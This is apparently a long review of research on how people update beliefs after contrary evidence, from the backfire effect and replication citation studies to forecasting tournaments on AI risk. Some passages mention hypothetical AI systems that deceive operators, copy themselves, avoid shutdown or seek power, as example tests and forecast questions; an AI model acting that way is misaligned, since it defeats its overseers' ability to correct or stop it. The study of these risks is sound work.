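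In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure with 118 people online. The table gives average ratings from both experiments on scales from −8 to 8. A positive change is a move towards supporting the death penalty.

| | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, replication | Opponents, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −0.6 |
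| Quality of the study that found none | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Reported change in own view after both | 1.5 | −1.7 | 2.6 | −3.1 |

In both experiments, each side thought that the study supporting its own view was the better one, which psychologists call biased assimilation. Each side also reported that its view had become stronger. In the 1979 experiment, students on both sides who had seen only a study's result reported moving towards that result. After reading the criticisms and replies, supporters of the death penalty reported becoming more supportive and opponents more opposed, even when the study contradicted their view. The replication did not clearly reproduce the initial movement towards a study's result, since supporters who saw only the contrary result reported almost no change.

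The weak point is that the researchers asked students how much their views had changed, instead of measuring those views before and after. A supporter who thinks the contrary study is shoddy may say that she is now more in favour to express her contempt for it. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured views directly has found that the two sides moved apart. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) did find polarization in reported change on the death penalty.

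*Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, a 1996 paper by Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao, concluded that mixed evidence turns some moderates into extremists, but infrequently. Other people move from no opinion to a moderate one, which Kuhn and Lao suggest calling "articulating a position".

Reported change may still reflect something real, because someone who says she is "more in favour" may mean that she has become more certain of her attitude. Subtracting one rating from another would miss this. Neither experiment measured certainty, so this is a guess.

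Biased assimilation is much better established than polarization. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) found that people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and judged them weaker. Kelly's defence of polarization relies on this kind of scrutiny, which can still explain why each side rates the evidence as it does. But the two sides probably do not move apart on average, so there may be no polarization for it to explain.

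### The search for the backfire effect

In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that a correction could strengthen the belief it was meant to correct. Conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that it did. The researchers called this the backfire effect, and many people took it as a warning that arguing with opponents is useless or counterproductive.

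Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for the backfire effect on a much larger scale. According to Poynter (2016), an early version of their work covered 36 topics and 8,100 people and found backfire only on the Iraq question, where it depended on the correction's wording. The final paper, *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2019), covered 52 topics and more than 10,100 people and found no correction that reliably backfired. Corrections significantly improved accuracy on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives, according to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018).

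Those experiments corrected politicians' factual claims. Guess and Coppock tested how people respond to evidence and arguments about contested policies, and this material is closer to the critiques that research communities exchange. They also randomly assigned people to see different evidence. The 1979 experiment had not done this, so it could not isolate the effect of either study that its participants read.

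Their first experiment surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans in June 2016, about ten days after a mass shooting in Orlando. Some people saw graphs suggesting that strict gun laws are associated with less gun violence, some saw graphs suggesting the opposite, and others saw neither. Neither kind of graph had much effect on a combined measure of policy views. But the graphs against gun control reduced support for stricter laws by 7 or 8 percentage points among people who had favoured them beforehand, which is the opposite of a backfire effect.

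In the second experiment, 1,169 people watched two videos about the minimum wage. Compared with mixed videos, two videos in favour of an increase raised supporters' preferred minimum wage by $1.40 and opponents' by $0.60, though the opponents' shift was less certain. Two videos against an increase lowered supporters' preferred wage by $1.70 and opponents' by $0.70. The third experiment gave 686 people various pairs of studies on the death penalty, modelled on those from 1979. (Both sample sizes come from the *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*.) Reading two studies that found deterrence, instead of two that found the opposite, raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale among both supporters and opponents.

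Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the evidence, and 11 were statistically significant. In the two experiments with follow-up surveys, the effects were smaller but still present at least ten days later.

The death penalty results also show that people can accept evidence about a premise without changing their conclusion much. Both sides' beliefs about deterrence moved by a full point, but support for the death penalty moved by only 0.7 points among supporters and 0.2 among opponents. This may be reasonable, since many opponents would reject executions even if they deterred murder. A critique could similarly change how researchers expect AI systems to behave in one situation while hardly changing their estimate of the overall danger.

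Guess and Coppock acknowledge that averages can hide a minority who move the wrong way. Northwestern University's *Who is persuasive?* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 3,000 people read arguments written by members of the public against their views on immigration, climate or transgender rights. About 30% of the attempts succeeded, and about 11% produced a backlash. Some of the movement in both directions is probably noise, because people often give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice.

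People can therefore rate evidence in a biased way and still update their beliefs reasonably. In the replication, participants rated contrary studies harshly, but beliefs in the same experiment still followed the evidence. Likewise, a researcher who publishes a scathing reply to a critique may have become less confident in her position after reading it. Her reply shows how good she thinks the critique is, which is a poor guide to how much it changed her mind.

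### Parallel movement and its exceptions

Coppock later argued in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) that partisans on both sides usually move in the same direction, by roughly similar amounts, when they receive the same information. Two camps that still disagree after years of shared evidence may therefore both have updated correctly. For example, if one group starts at 70% confidence in a claim and another at 30%, and both see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.5, they should end at 54% and 18%.

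Kim (2025), in *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts*, looked for conditions in which opposing partisans do not move in the same direction in response to the same evidence. In the first of two experiments, 1,514 Americans read either an article on whether Barack Obama's health care law was raising or lowering costs, or something unrelated. Democrats and Republicans both moved towards whatever evidence they read, even when it favoured the other party. On average, the articles narrowed the gap between the parties' attitudes to the law by about four percentage points. Weak evidence moved people less than strong evidence but did not make them more partisan. Most of the effects had faded after 80 days, and people forgot welcome evidence as readily as unwelcome evidence.

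In the second experiment, which had 4,506 participants, Kim had some people do a task designed to make them feel hostile to the other party before they read about the law. Some articles also contained insults. Under these conditions, people became less receptive to unwelcome evidence and more receptive to welcome evidence, and the two parties ended up further apart than if they had read nothing about the law.

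This divergence is better evidence of bias than the 1979 ratings. Someone may reasonably doubt a study that contradicts what she knows, as an oncologist might doubt a report that herbs cure cancer. But Kim induced hostility in randomly chosen participants, so they had no better grounds for doubt than the others. In the AI dispute, a critic who mocks the people she hopes to persuade may therefore harden their views even if her evidence is good. Her mockery could also make her own side too ready to accept her argument.

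Arguing for a side can also bias how people take in evidence. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, tested for bias by varying the order in which people received information, which under Bayes' rule should not affect their final beliefs. In their first experiment, 1,500 Americans read about ballot proposals, including a reason for or against each one and a list of politicians who supported or opposed it. Learning which party's politicians backed a proposal had no greater effect before reading the reason than after, so Little and Nunnari found no sign that party loyalty had distorted how people read the reason.

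In the second experiment, researchers assigned participants to argue for or against a proposal. Among people who learned their side only after reading the evidence, those arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposal than those arguing against. The difference was nearly 12% among people who knew their side from the start. This second group's opinions drifted towards their assigned side as they read. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, that drift accounted for about half of the extra effect.

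The students in the study by Gamba and colleagues also moved towards the side they argued for, but this experiment suggests that some of the shift happens before anyone starts writing. Someone who opens a critique intending to rebut it is in a similar position to the participants who knew their side from the start. She could instead read it and record her credence before deciding whether to reply, or first ask a colleague who isn't writing a reply to assess it. Little and Nunnari speculate that activists, politicians and others who spend their time arguing about politics may be more prone to this bias than voters. The same could be true of the most active writers on AI risk in both camps.

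### Imagining the opposite result

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, compared two instructions for reducing biased assimilation. In one of their experiments, people again judged studies on a contested issue. The bias shrank when people were told to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result, but not when they were told to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

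The specific question probably works better because people already think they are being fair. A supporter of the death penalty who objects that ten neighbouring states are too small a sample thinks she is making a sound statistical point. If she imagines the same ten states showing deterrence, she may notice that she would not have objected to the sample size. A second experiment found a similar benefit when people tested their impressions of someone's personality.

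Researchers on both sides can apply this question to experiments on AI. A worried researcher who accepts a test in which a model deceived its operators can ask whether she would have trusted the same test if the model had been honest. An optimist who calls the test artificial can ask whether he would still have called it that if the model had been honest. The question requires only one judgement, so it should avoid the problem Sanna and colleagues found when people struggled to list ten alternatives.

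Asking how one would judge a study if its result were reversed can reveal a double standard, but it cannot show whether that double standard is justified. An oncologist would be less critical of a study of a herbal treatment if it had found no effect, and she would be right, because earlier evidence makes that result more likely. A researcher who discovers a double standard still has to ask whether she has earlier evidence to support it. The method is also harder to use on forecasts, which have no result to reverse, although a reader can ask whether she would accept the same form of argument for the opposite conclusion.

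### From the public to specialists

Almost all of these experiments involved students or members of the public. The results suggest that a civil, well-supported critique usually won't push people further from its conclusion, so a research community has little reason to avoid critics for fear of hardening its members' views. However, there is good evidence that people keep beliefs after the evidence for them has been discredited, and that preparing to argue for a position makes people too receptive to that position.

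Specialists know more than the public, so a single study should usually change their views less, and a small change is weak evidence of bias. They also have more detailed background beliefs, so they may diverge after reading the same report, as Ann and Ben did, more often than the public does and with better reason.

But expertise also makes it easier to explain a result, and the firefighter students who wrote explanations kept more of their belief. Experts can show biased assimilation too. For *Publication Prejudices*, the psychologist Michael Mahoney sent journal referees manuscripts that described the same procedure but reported different results. The referees were harsher when the results contradicted their theoretical perspective. Their prior knowledge may have justified some of that harshness, but they were judging the same methods.

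## How scientists respond to published refutations

Mahoney's referees each judged an unpublished manuscript. When someone refutes a well-known finding in print, a whole field has years to respond, and part of its response appears in later papers. Researchers usually study that response by collecting the papers that cite the original finding and recording whether each paper supports the finding and whether it mentions the refutation.

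Citation records show what scientists write, which may differ from what they believe. A biologist can cite a famous paper out of habit, or only for its method. If she stops believing the paper, she may stop citing it and so drop out of the sample without ever criticising it.

### Vitamin E after the large trials

In 1993 two observational studies reported that people who had taken vitamin E for two years had fewer cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks, than people who took none (37% fewer among men and 41% fewer among women). Such studies cannot rule out that people who choose to take vitamins are healthier in other ways. Randomised trials largely avoid this problem because chance decides who takes the vitamin. One trial found a benefit in 1996, but many later ones found none. In the most cited of these, the HOPE trial of 2000, people taking vitamin E had slightly more cardiovascular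 events than the others, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance.

In *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature* (2007), Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis classified 165 articles that cited the 1993 studies by their stance on vitamin E. They also examined articles from 2006 that cited two other influential papers. One was a 1981 review proposing that beta-carotene prevents cancer, which trials contradicted between 1994 and 1996. The other was a 1996 study that linked estrogen to a lower risk of Alzheimer's disease, which a trial contradicted in 2004.

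| Claim, and year of the citing articles | Articles | Favourable | Equivocal | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin E, 1997 | 53 | 77% | 21% | 2% |
| Vitamin E, 2001 | 56 | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| Vitamin E, 2005 | 56 | 50% | 16% | 34% |
| Beta-carotene, 2006 | 16 | 63% | 19% | 19% |
| Estrogen, 2006 | 47 | 62% | 30% | 9% |

Half the articles citing the 1993 studies still favoured vitamin E five years after the HOPE trial. But that figure understates the change, because scientists also cited the studies much less. By 2006 their annual citations had fallen to 20% of their peak, while citations to everything the same journal published in 1993 were still at 55% of their 1997 level. If about half of the 2006 citations were also favourable, annual favourable citations had fallen by almost 90%, and the ordinary ageing of papers explains only part of that.

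Articles that cite the 1993 studies are also more likely than others to defend them. Tatsioni and colleagues therefore took a separate sample of 29 articles from 2005 that cited the HOPE trial. Only 21% of these favoured vitamin E and 41% were unfavourable, but 38% still reached no clear conclusion.

Most of the continued support came from articles that did not mention the contrary evidence. Among articles from 2001 and 2005 that cited the HOPE trial as well as the 1993 studies, the odds of a favourable stance were roughly a twentieth of what they had been in 1997. The odds had not reliably changed among those that did not cite HOPE. A decade after the trials against beta-carotene appeared, nine of the ten articles that favoured it cited none of them. It is unclear from the citations whether these omissions were deliberate.

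Some authors did answer the trials. They argued that the patients had the wrong genes or diet, or were already too ill to benefit. They also argued that the trials had used synthetic vitamin E or the wrong dose, or that patients should have taken it with fatty meals. Others blamed beta-carotene, which some patients had also taken, or said that the trials had not lasted long enough.

Any of these explanations could be true, but almost every trial differs from an observational study in some of these ways, so being able to offer one is very weak evidence that the vitamin works. One explanation, that antioxidants might need more than five years to work, also fits poorly with the claim it defends, because the 1993 studies had reported large benefits after two. Tatsioni and colleagues accepted that many of the explanations might be valid, but thought the pattern was also consistent with "a belief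 that is defended at all cost". A defender could have shown that her belief was open to refutation by naming a trial that would change her mind if it found no benefit, such as one that gave natural vitamin E to people in the early stages of heart disease.

### Selective citation

Authors can also make a claim look better supported than it is by leaving out contrary studies. In 2009 Greenberg traced citations about the theory that the protein beta amyloid plays a part in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. He found that researchers cited the theory heavily and ignored multiple studies that contradicted it, according to Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021) in *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*. Greenberg also found that authors often misrepresented the papers they cited, according to *Micropublications*, a paper proposing a format for linking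 scientific claims directly to their evidence.

Suppose one laboratory finds the protein in diseased muscle and another, using an equally good method, does not. Ten later papers then cite only the first laboratory. A newcomer finds eleven papers in favour of the theory and none against it, although the evidence consists of one experiment on each side. If she treats the eleven papers as independent, she makes the same mistake as a group that counts ten versions of one objection as ten tests. This can happen without any dishonesty, since each of the ten authors may have copied the reference from an earlier paper. Some may have had good reasons to reject the contrary experiment, but the newcomer cannot assess reasons that nobody published.

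### Rebuttals in fisheries science

The vitamin E trials produced new data, but many refutations argue that the original authors misread the data they had. In 2011 Jeannette Banobi, Trevor Branch and Ray Hilborn published a study of such rebuttals in fisheries science, using seven prominent papers from *Nature* and *Science* that had attracted 24 rebuttals. F1000's *Rebut this* (2011) reports that the seven papers had received 2,982 citations and the rebuttals 323. On average, the originals received 17 times as many citations per year as the rebuttals.

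*Is Something Fishy Going On?* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2011) reports that only about 5% of citations to the rebutted papers were critical, and that neither support for these papers nor their number of citations declined after the rebuttals appeared. Articles that cited a rebuttal were mostly neutral about the original paper, while those that didn't accepted it uncritically. Some authors cited a rebuttal as if it agreed with the paper it attacked, often enough that the researchers had to create a category for it.

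Rebuttals in less prestigious journals did better. They averaged 7.2 pages, compared with 1.7 for those in *Nature* and *Science*, and The Scholarly Kitchen suggests that they argued their case more fully and reached more of the relevant specialists.

Seven papers from one field are a small sample. Branch and Hilborn had also written rebuttals of one of the papers, so they were not neutral about whether the rebuttals deserved more attention. A commenter on The Scholarly Kitchen's article points out that scientists in some fields stop citing a discredited paper, and so have no reason to cite its rebuttal. That may be common elsewhere, but it cannot be the main explanation here, because citations to the original papers did not fall.

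Scientists may drop a disputed claim and still cite the original paper, because a paper can make several claims and critics may dispute only one. *Citation Patterns of a Controversial and High-Impact Paper* (Branch, 2013) examined citations of a 2006 article by Boris Worm and colleagues, which Branch and Hilborn had criticised. Worm and colleagues argued that the loss of marine species harms the benefits people get from the oceans. They also projected that every species people then fished would have collapsed by 2048, a date the press release emphasised. The projection attracted ten rebuttals, but only 11% of 664 later papers that cited the article mentioned the projection, while 40% mentioned its main argument about biodiversity. Most of the seemingly uncritical citations therefore did not endorse the disputed claim.

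The projection appeared in only one of the 55 later papers that any of the original authors helped to write, compared with 12% of papers by other people. They may have quietly given it up, or it may never have mattered much to them. The projection was most popular with authors who probably did not know about the controversy, such as those writing alone or in journals of business or religion. For vitamin E, by contrast, specialist journals were far more likely than general medical ones to publish favourable articles, perhaps because specialists cited the claim to justify their own research.

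### After failed replications

Hardwicke and colleagues chose four cases from psychology in which a replication was clearly stronger evidence than the original study, with 23 to 211 times as many participants. One case concerned ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it for the next task. The classic 1998 experiment had 67 participants and found an effect of 2.05 standard deviations. In 2016, 23 laboratories tested 2,141 people and found an effect of 0.04.

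The replication made little difference to how psychologists cited the 1998 paper. About 79% of citations were favourable before it and 77% afterwards, and only about a fifth of later articles mentioned it. Citations changed more for an experiment suggesting that people's facial expressions influence their emotions. Favourable citations fell from 88% to 78%, and unfavourable ones rose from none to 7%. The share of articles that mentioned the replication rose from 13% to 41% over three years.

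Across all the cases, 60 articles mentioned the replication and still cited the original study favourably, and about half of them gave a reason. Most of the counterarguments that Hardwicke and colleagues found, 45 out of 58, said that the replication had used a different method or different conditions. The ego-depletion replication had used a modified, computer-based task, so this objection had some basis. The original authors had helped write only three of the 45 articles that contained such arguments, so the people making them were not mainly protecting their own work. About half of these articles also reported new data, which is a more promising response than argument alone.

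Studies with larger samples found that failed replications had little effect on citations. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (von Hippel, 2022) followed 98 articles from 2008 whose studies a replication project had tried to repeat by 2015. Failed replications reduced citations by only 5% to 9% relative to successful ones, a difference that could have been due to chance. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original study also cited its replication. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* (Schafmeister, 2021) examined 95 replications from the same project and also found little change.

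Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, found a clearer effect in 228 papers that had failed to replicate. They used each paper's earlier citations to estimate how many it would have received without the failure. Actual citations were 14% lower on average, and the gap widened over time. Some later citations were critical, so favourable citations probably fell further.

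However, psychologists were also becoming more suspicious of small studies during those years, which could have reduced citations to these papers even without the replication attempts. Von Hippel's comparison partly avoids this problem, because the successfully replicated papers came from the same years, and its estimate was smaller. The true effect is probably a modest decline.

A modest decline is sometimes reasonable. Tyner and colleagues reported in 2026 that only about half of the claims they examined replicated, and that the problem extended beyond psychology and neuroscience. According to the blog Replication Index, many of the failures could be false negatives, where the effect is real but the new study missed it. Suppose a psychologist is 70% confident in a finding, and that a replication would detect a real effect only half the time and would fail 95% of the time if there were no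 effect. A failure should lower her confidence to 55%. If the replication were large enough to detect a real effect 99% of the time, a failure should lower it to about 2%. Scientists may therefore have reason to react mildly to many individual failures, but this does not excuse ignoring replications as large as those that Hardwicke and colleagues chose.

Replications can also be wrong, and corrections to them can go unnoticed. *Confounds in "Failed" Replications* describes several failed replications from the 2015 project in which the original authors found problems in the replicators' data. Most of their responses are now attached to the project's online records, but no one has changed the status of those replications from "failed" to "invalid" or "inconclusive". The article's examples are selected, so they do not show how common such errors are.

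### What psychologists said they believed

*Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021) measured belief directly by asking 1,096 psychologists, from graduate students to professors, about findings before and after large replications. Each participant read summaries of up to three original studies and estimated the probability that each effect was real and more than trivial, meaning larger than 0.1 standard deviations. Between a year and 18 months later, they read the replication results and estimated it again. McDiarmid compared their answers with a Bayesian benchmark, which combined each person's starting beliefs with the new data.

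The psychologists changed their beliefs substantially, but by less than the benchmark recommended. When the replication should have lowered their confidence, they went from 63% to 28% on average, compared with a benchmark of 5%. When it should have raised their confidence, they went from 68% to 80%, compared with a benchmark of 97%. These changes were about 60% and 40% of the recommended size. Like the firefighter students, the psychologists kept part of a belief after seeing evidence against it, but they also responded too little to evidence that supported a belief.

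The benchmark assumes that people fully trust the replication. Someone who thought there was a 40% chance that it was uninformative could reasonably have stopped at about 28%. But distrust cannot easily explain the whole gap. Some participants gave the replication the highest quality rating and saw only minor differences from the original study. When the evidence should have lowered their confidence, they ended at 17%, while their benchmark was 4%.

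The scientists showed little sign of protecting their beliefs. Unlike Mahoney's referees, they did not clearly become more critical of a replication's methods once they knew that its result contradicted them. They also changed their minds at least as much as they had predicted. Those with a personal stake in a finding lowered their confidence more than others did, but slightly less than others who had started out equally confident. Expertise in confirmation bias made no difference.

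These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that scientists ignore refutations out of stubbornness. McDiarmid gave every participant a clear summary of the replication, whereas most authors who cite an old study may never look for a replication. But participants knew researchers were recording their answers, and they did not have to defend their views in public. Hardwicke and colleagues warn that scientists may behave differently when they have invested years in a finding and their peers are watching. About 40% of the psychologists who completed the first survey are missing from the analysis, mostly because they did not return, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in replication.

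### Persuasion or replacement

A field can change its conclusions without any of its members changing their minds, if people with other views replace them. The physicist Max Planck thought new scientific truths usually win this way, as their opponents die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined what happened to areas of the life sciences when an eminent scientist died prematurely. Such deaths are useful to study because their timing usually has little to do with the state of the field.

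After a leading scientist died, the scientist's collaborators published less in the area and other scientists published more. Azoulay and colleagues put the increase at 8.6% in an earlier version of the paper, which covered 452 deaths. The newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that outsiders seem reluctant to challenge a leading scientist who is still alive. The scientist's allies may be part of the obstacle, since the earlier version also reports that intellectual, social and resource barriers kept outsiders away, and that outsiders entered only areas less hostile to new ideas.

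This is good evidence that leading scientists influence who works on a subject, but weaker evidence that their fields were wrong or that living scientists cannot be persuaded. The study counted papers and citations, not beliefs, and newcomers may ask new questions without rejecting the old answers. An increase of 8.6% is also too small to suggest that fields change only when leading scientists die. In McDiarmid's study, the same group of psychologists lowered their confidence by 35 percentage points within 18 months.

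Researchers may also drop a question without settling it. *Psychology, replication & beyond*, an opinion article, compares disputes in psychology to trench warfare, in which supporters cite the successful replications, sceptics cite the failures, and both eventually lose interest. A fall in citations would then look as if the field had corrected an error, even though nobody had changed their mind.

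### New data and new arguments

Scientists seem to respond more to new data than to new arguments. Support for vitamin E fell substantially after the trials, and psychologists changed their minds when they saw large replications. In fisheries science, 24 rebuttals made no visible difference to how authors cited seven papers.

That comparison is rough, because the studies covered different fields and the large trials were probably much stronger evidence than a two-page rebuttal. But data do have some advantages over arguments. A reader can grasp the result of a trial from one sentence, but to tell who is right in a dispute, she has to work through the rebuttal and perhaps the reply to it. Data can also surprise the people who collect them, whereas people rarely publish an argument without knowing which side it will support.

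New data alone do not end a dispute, as the long list of excuses for the vitamin E trials shows. The original authors' response also matters. *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings* reports experiments in which belief in a finding dropped sharply when its own authors acknowledged that new data had invalidated it. Worm's colleagues may have stopped believing the 2048 projection, but leaving it out of their later papers did not make that clear to other scientists.

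The fisheries dispute eventually moved forward through what amounted to an adversarial collaboration. Branch recounts that Worm and Hilborn met for a radio interview and decided that their public quarrel was helping nobody. They recruited about 20 other scientists and assembled new data together. The results supported part of each side's case. Stocks were below the target level in 63% of the fisheries they assessed, but in seven of ten well-studied ecosystems people were now fishing at or below a sustainable rate, which should allow stocks to recover.

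Many exchanges about AI risk are closer to the fisheries rebuttals than to the vitamin E trials, because they offer new arguments about evidence both camps already have. If a critique of one camp has no visible effect, that camp's members may have good answers to it, or they may never have read it.

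## Studies of people arguing about AI risk

Some researchers have brought the two camps on AI risk together, let them argue, and recorded their forecasts before and after. Citation records, by contrast, cannot show whether people in one camp have read the other camp's case.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest attempt, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either experts on subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, or superforecasters, who have exceptional records of predicting world events. They made forecasts alone, then in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasoning. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments.

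AI experts and superforecasters did not persuade each other much. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a broader category of catastrophe, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. The groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years but still disagreed about extinction.

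Some readers blamed the format. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction before, and could not absorb them in a few months while also discussing a dozen other questions. The worried side may have been unprepared too. Peter McCluskey, a participant, wrote that he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people thought recent AI progress was hype, and he was not ready to explain why he disagreed.

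### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again, with 22 people and AI as the only topic. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which the two sides worked together to find out what would change their minds. The journal *Risk Analysis* published it in December 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

The 11 "sceptics", nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had stood out for their reasoning. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended some of the concerned participants. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe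 by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. They also argued on a forum, where moderators stepped in if the discussion turned combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. The sceptics also had extra reading that made the case for AI risk, and most of them attended sessions where they could question experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. If the sceptics had lacked only exposure to the other side's arguments, they should have changed their views more.

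| Forecast of existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Sceptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of those six said governments and the public had started to take the risk seriously, which had happened outside the project, after the release of GPT-4. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. A fifth now thought it more likely that AI would take control without destroying humanity, and the sixth gave no reason. So at most three of the six changed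 their minds because of something they heard in the discussions.

How much the groups converged depends on the scale. The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but by only 8% in log odds. The odds that the median concerned participant gave were 333 times the median sceptic's at the start and about 208 times at the end.

### Whether the two groups understood each other

At the end, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and compared each group's arguments for its own view with the other group's account of them. The lists mostly matched. Both groups said the sceptics argued that extinction would need many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is very hard, and that the arguments for risk are mostly theoretical. Both also said the concerned group expected rapid progress and thought it very hard to make AI systems pursue the goals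 people intend.

The sceptics often attributed to the concerned group the argument that people should take precautions against even unlikely disasters, but the concerned group seldom listed it. One sceptic, writing as a concerned participant, began a point with "Their smug dismissiveness notwithstanding".

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement. That seems right, but it was the researchers' own judgement. An Ideological Turing Test would have asked each group whether it accepted the other's summaries of its views. Some participants complained that the other group misunderstood them. Three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group, and one sceptic was dissatisfied with the concerned group.

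### What a crux is worth

The researchers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them events that might happen by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of these and about an hour each on four others. For each one, they estimated how likely the event was and the risk of catastrophe if it happened. The researchers then calculated the risk if it did not happen, since the two risks, weighted by the probability of each outcome, must average to the person's current estimate.

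A good crux is an event that is reasonably likely and would change the estimate a lot. Writing C for the event and U for the catastrophe, the value of learning whether C happens is:

P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

D measures how far a new probability p is from an old one q:

D(p, q) = p × log(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

In the researchers' example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If that happens, she would raise her estimate to 28%, and if it doesn't, her estimate must fall to 15.7%. Using logarithms to base 10, the two parts of the formula come to 0.0028 and 0.0017, so the question is worth 0.0045 to her. That is about 2% of the maximum, 0.217, which is what she would gain from learning whether the catastrophe itself will happen. The group's best questions were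 about as informative. The best question for the concerned participants gave the median person 2.4% of the maximum, and the best for the sceptics gave 1.2%.

The researchers also looked for questions whose answers would bring the two groups closer together. The best was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can acquire resources, plan how to copy themselves, and avoid being switched off outside a controlled setting. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. This question was the best one for about 40% of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

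In a typical pair, whom the report calls Yael and Blake, Yael was concerned and put the risk at 22.9%, while Blake was sceptical and put it at 0.20%. If METR reached that conclusion, their estimates would move further apart, to 30.5% and 0.22%. If it did not, they would move closer together, to 19.4% and 0.196%. Yael thought there was a 31.5% chance that METR would reach it and Blake thought there was a 15% chance, which the researchers combined into 22%. On average, the gap would shrink from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.7, a reduction of 5.35% on the logarithmic scale the researchers used to measure disagreement.

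The low figure partly reflects how little anyone can learn by 2030 about the rest of the century. It also follows from conservation of expected evidence. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, so sceptics cannot expect to change their minds much.

The participants also disagreed about what the events would mean. The researchers describe an imaginary pair who put the risk at 1% and 40% but agree that it would be 90% if AI transformed the economy by 2030 and tiny otherwise. They disagree only about whether the economy will be transformed, so they will agree almost completely once they find out. The real groups would still disagree if METR reached its conclusion, with the median sceptic putting the risk at 1% and the median concerned participant at 25%. Participants may also have pictured different events. Someone who expects AI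 to be dangerous might imagine a system resisting a government that wants to shut it down, while a sceptic might imagine a system that only just meets the definition.

The table gives the median answers for some of the questions, with the concerned group first and the sceptics second.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens | Risk if it happens | Risk if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR finds the three abilities | 25%, 1% | 25%, 1.0% | 22.8%, 0.10% |
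| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20%, 3% | 6%, 0.10% | 32.4%, 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30%, 5% | 28%, 1.0% | 16.7%, 0.02% |
| A developer tries to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30%, 5% | 30%, 0.20% | 17.8%, 0.12% |
| AI solves one of a set of famous mathematical problems | 10%, 20% | 20%, 0.12% | 23.8%, 0.10% |
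| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25%, 10% | 25%, 0.10% | 25%, 0.10% |

Each group would learn most from a change of mind among people like its own members. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said that a change of mind among those researchers would make no difference to them. The concerned participants were somewhat more willing to learn from superforecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly expected that anything that convinced people whose reasoning they trusted would convince them too, rather than planning to copy their peers. Even so, the pattern resembles O'Connor and Weatherall's model, in which scientists stop learning from people they disagree with.

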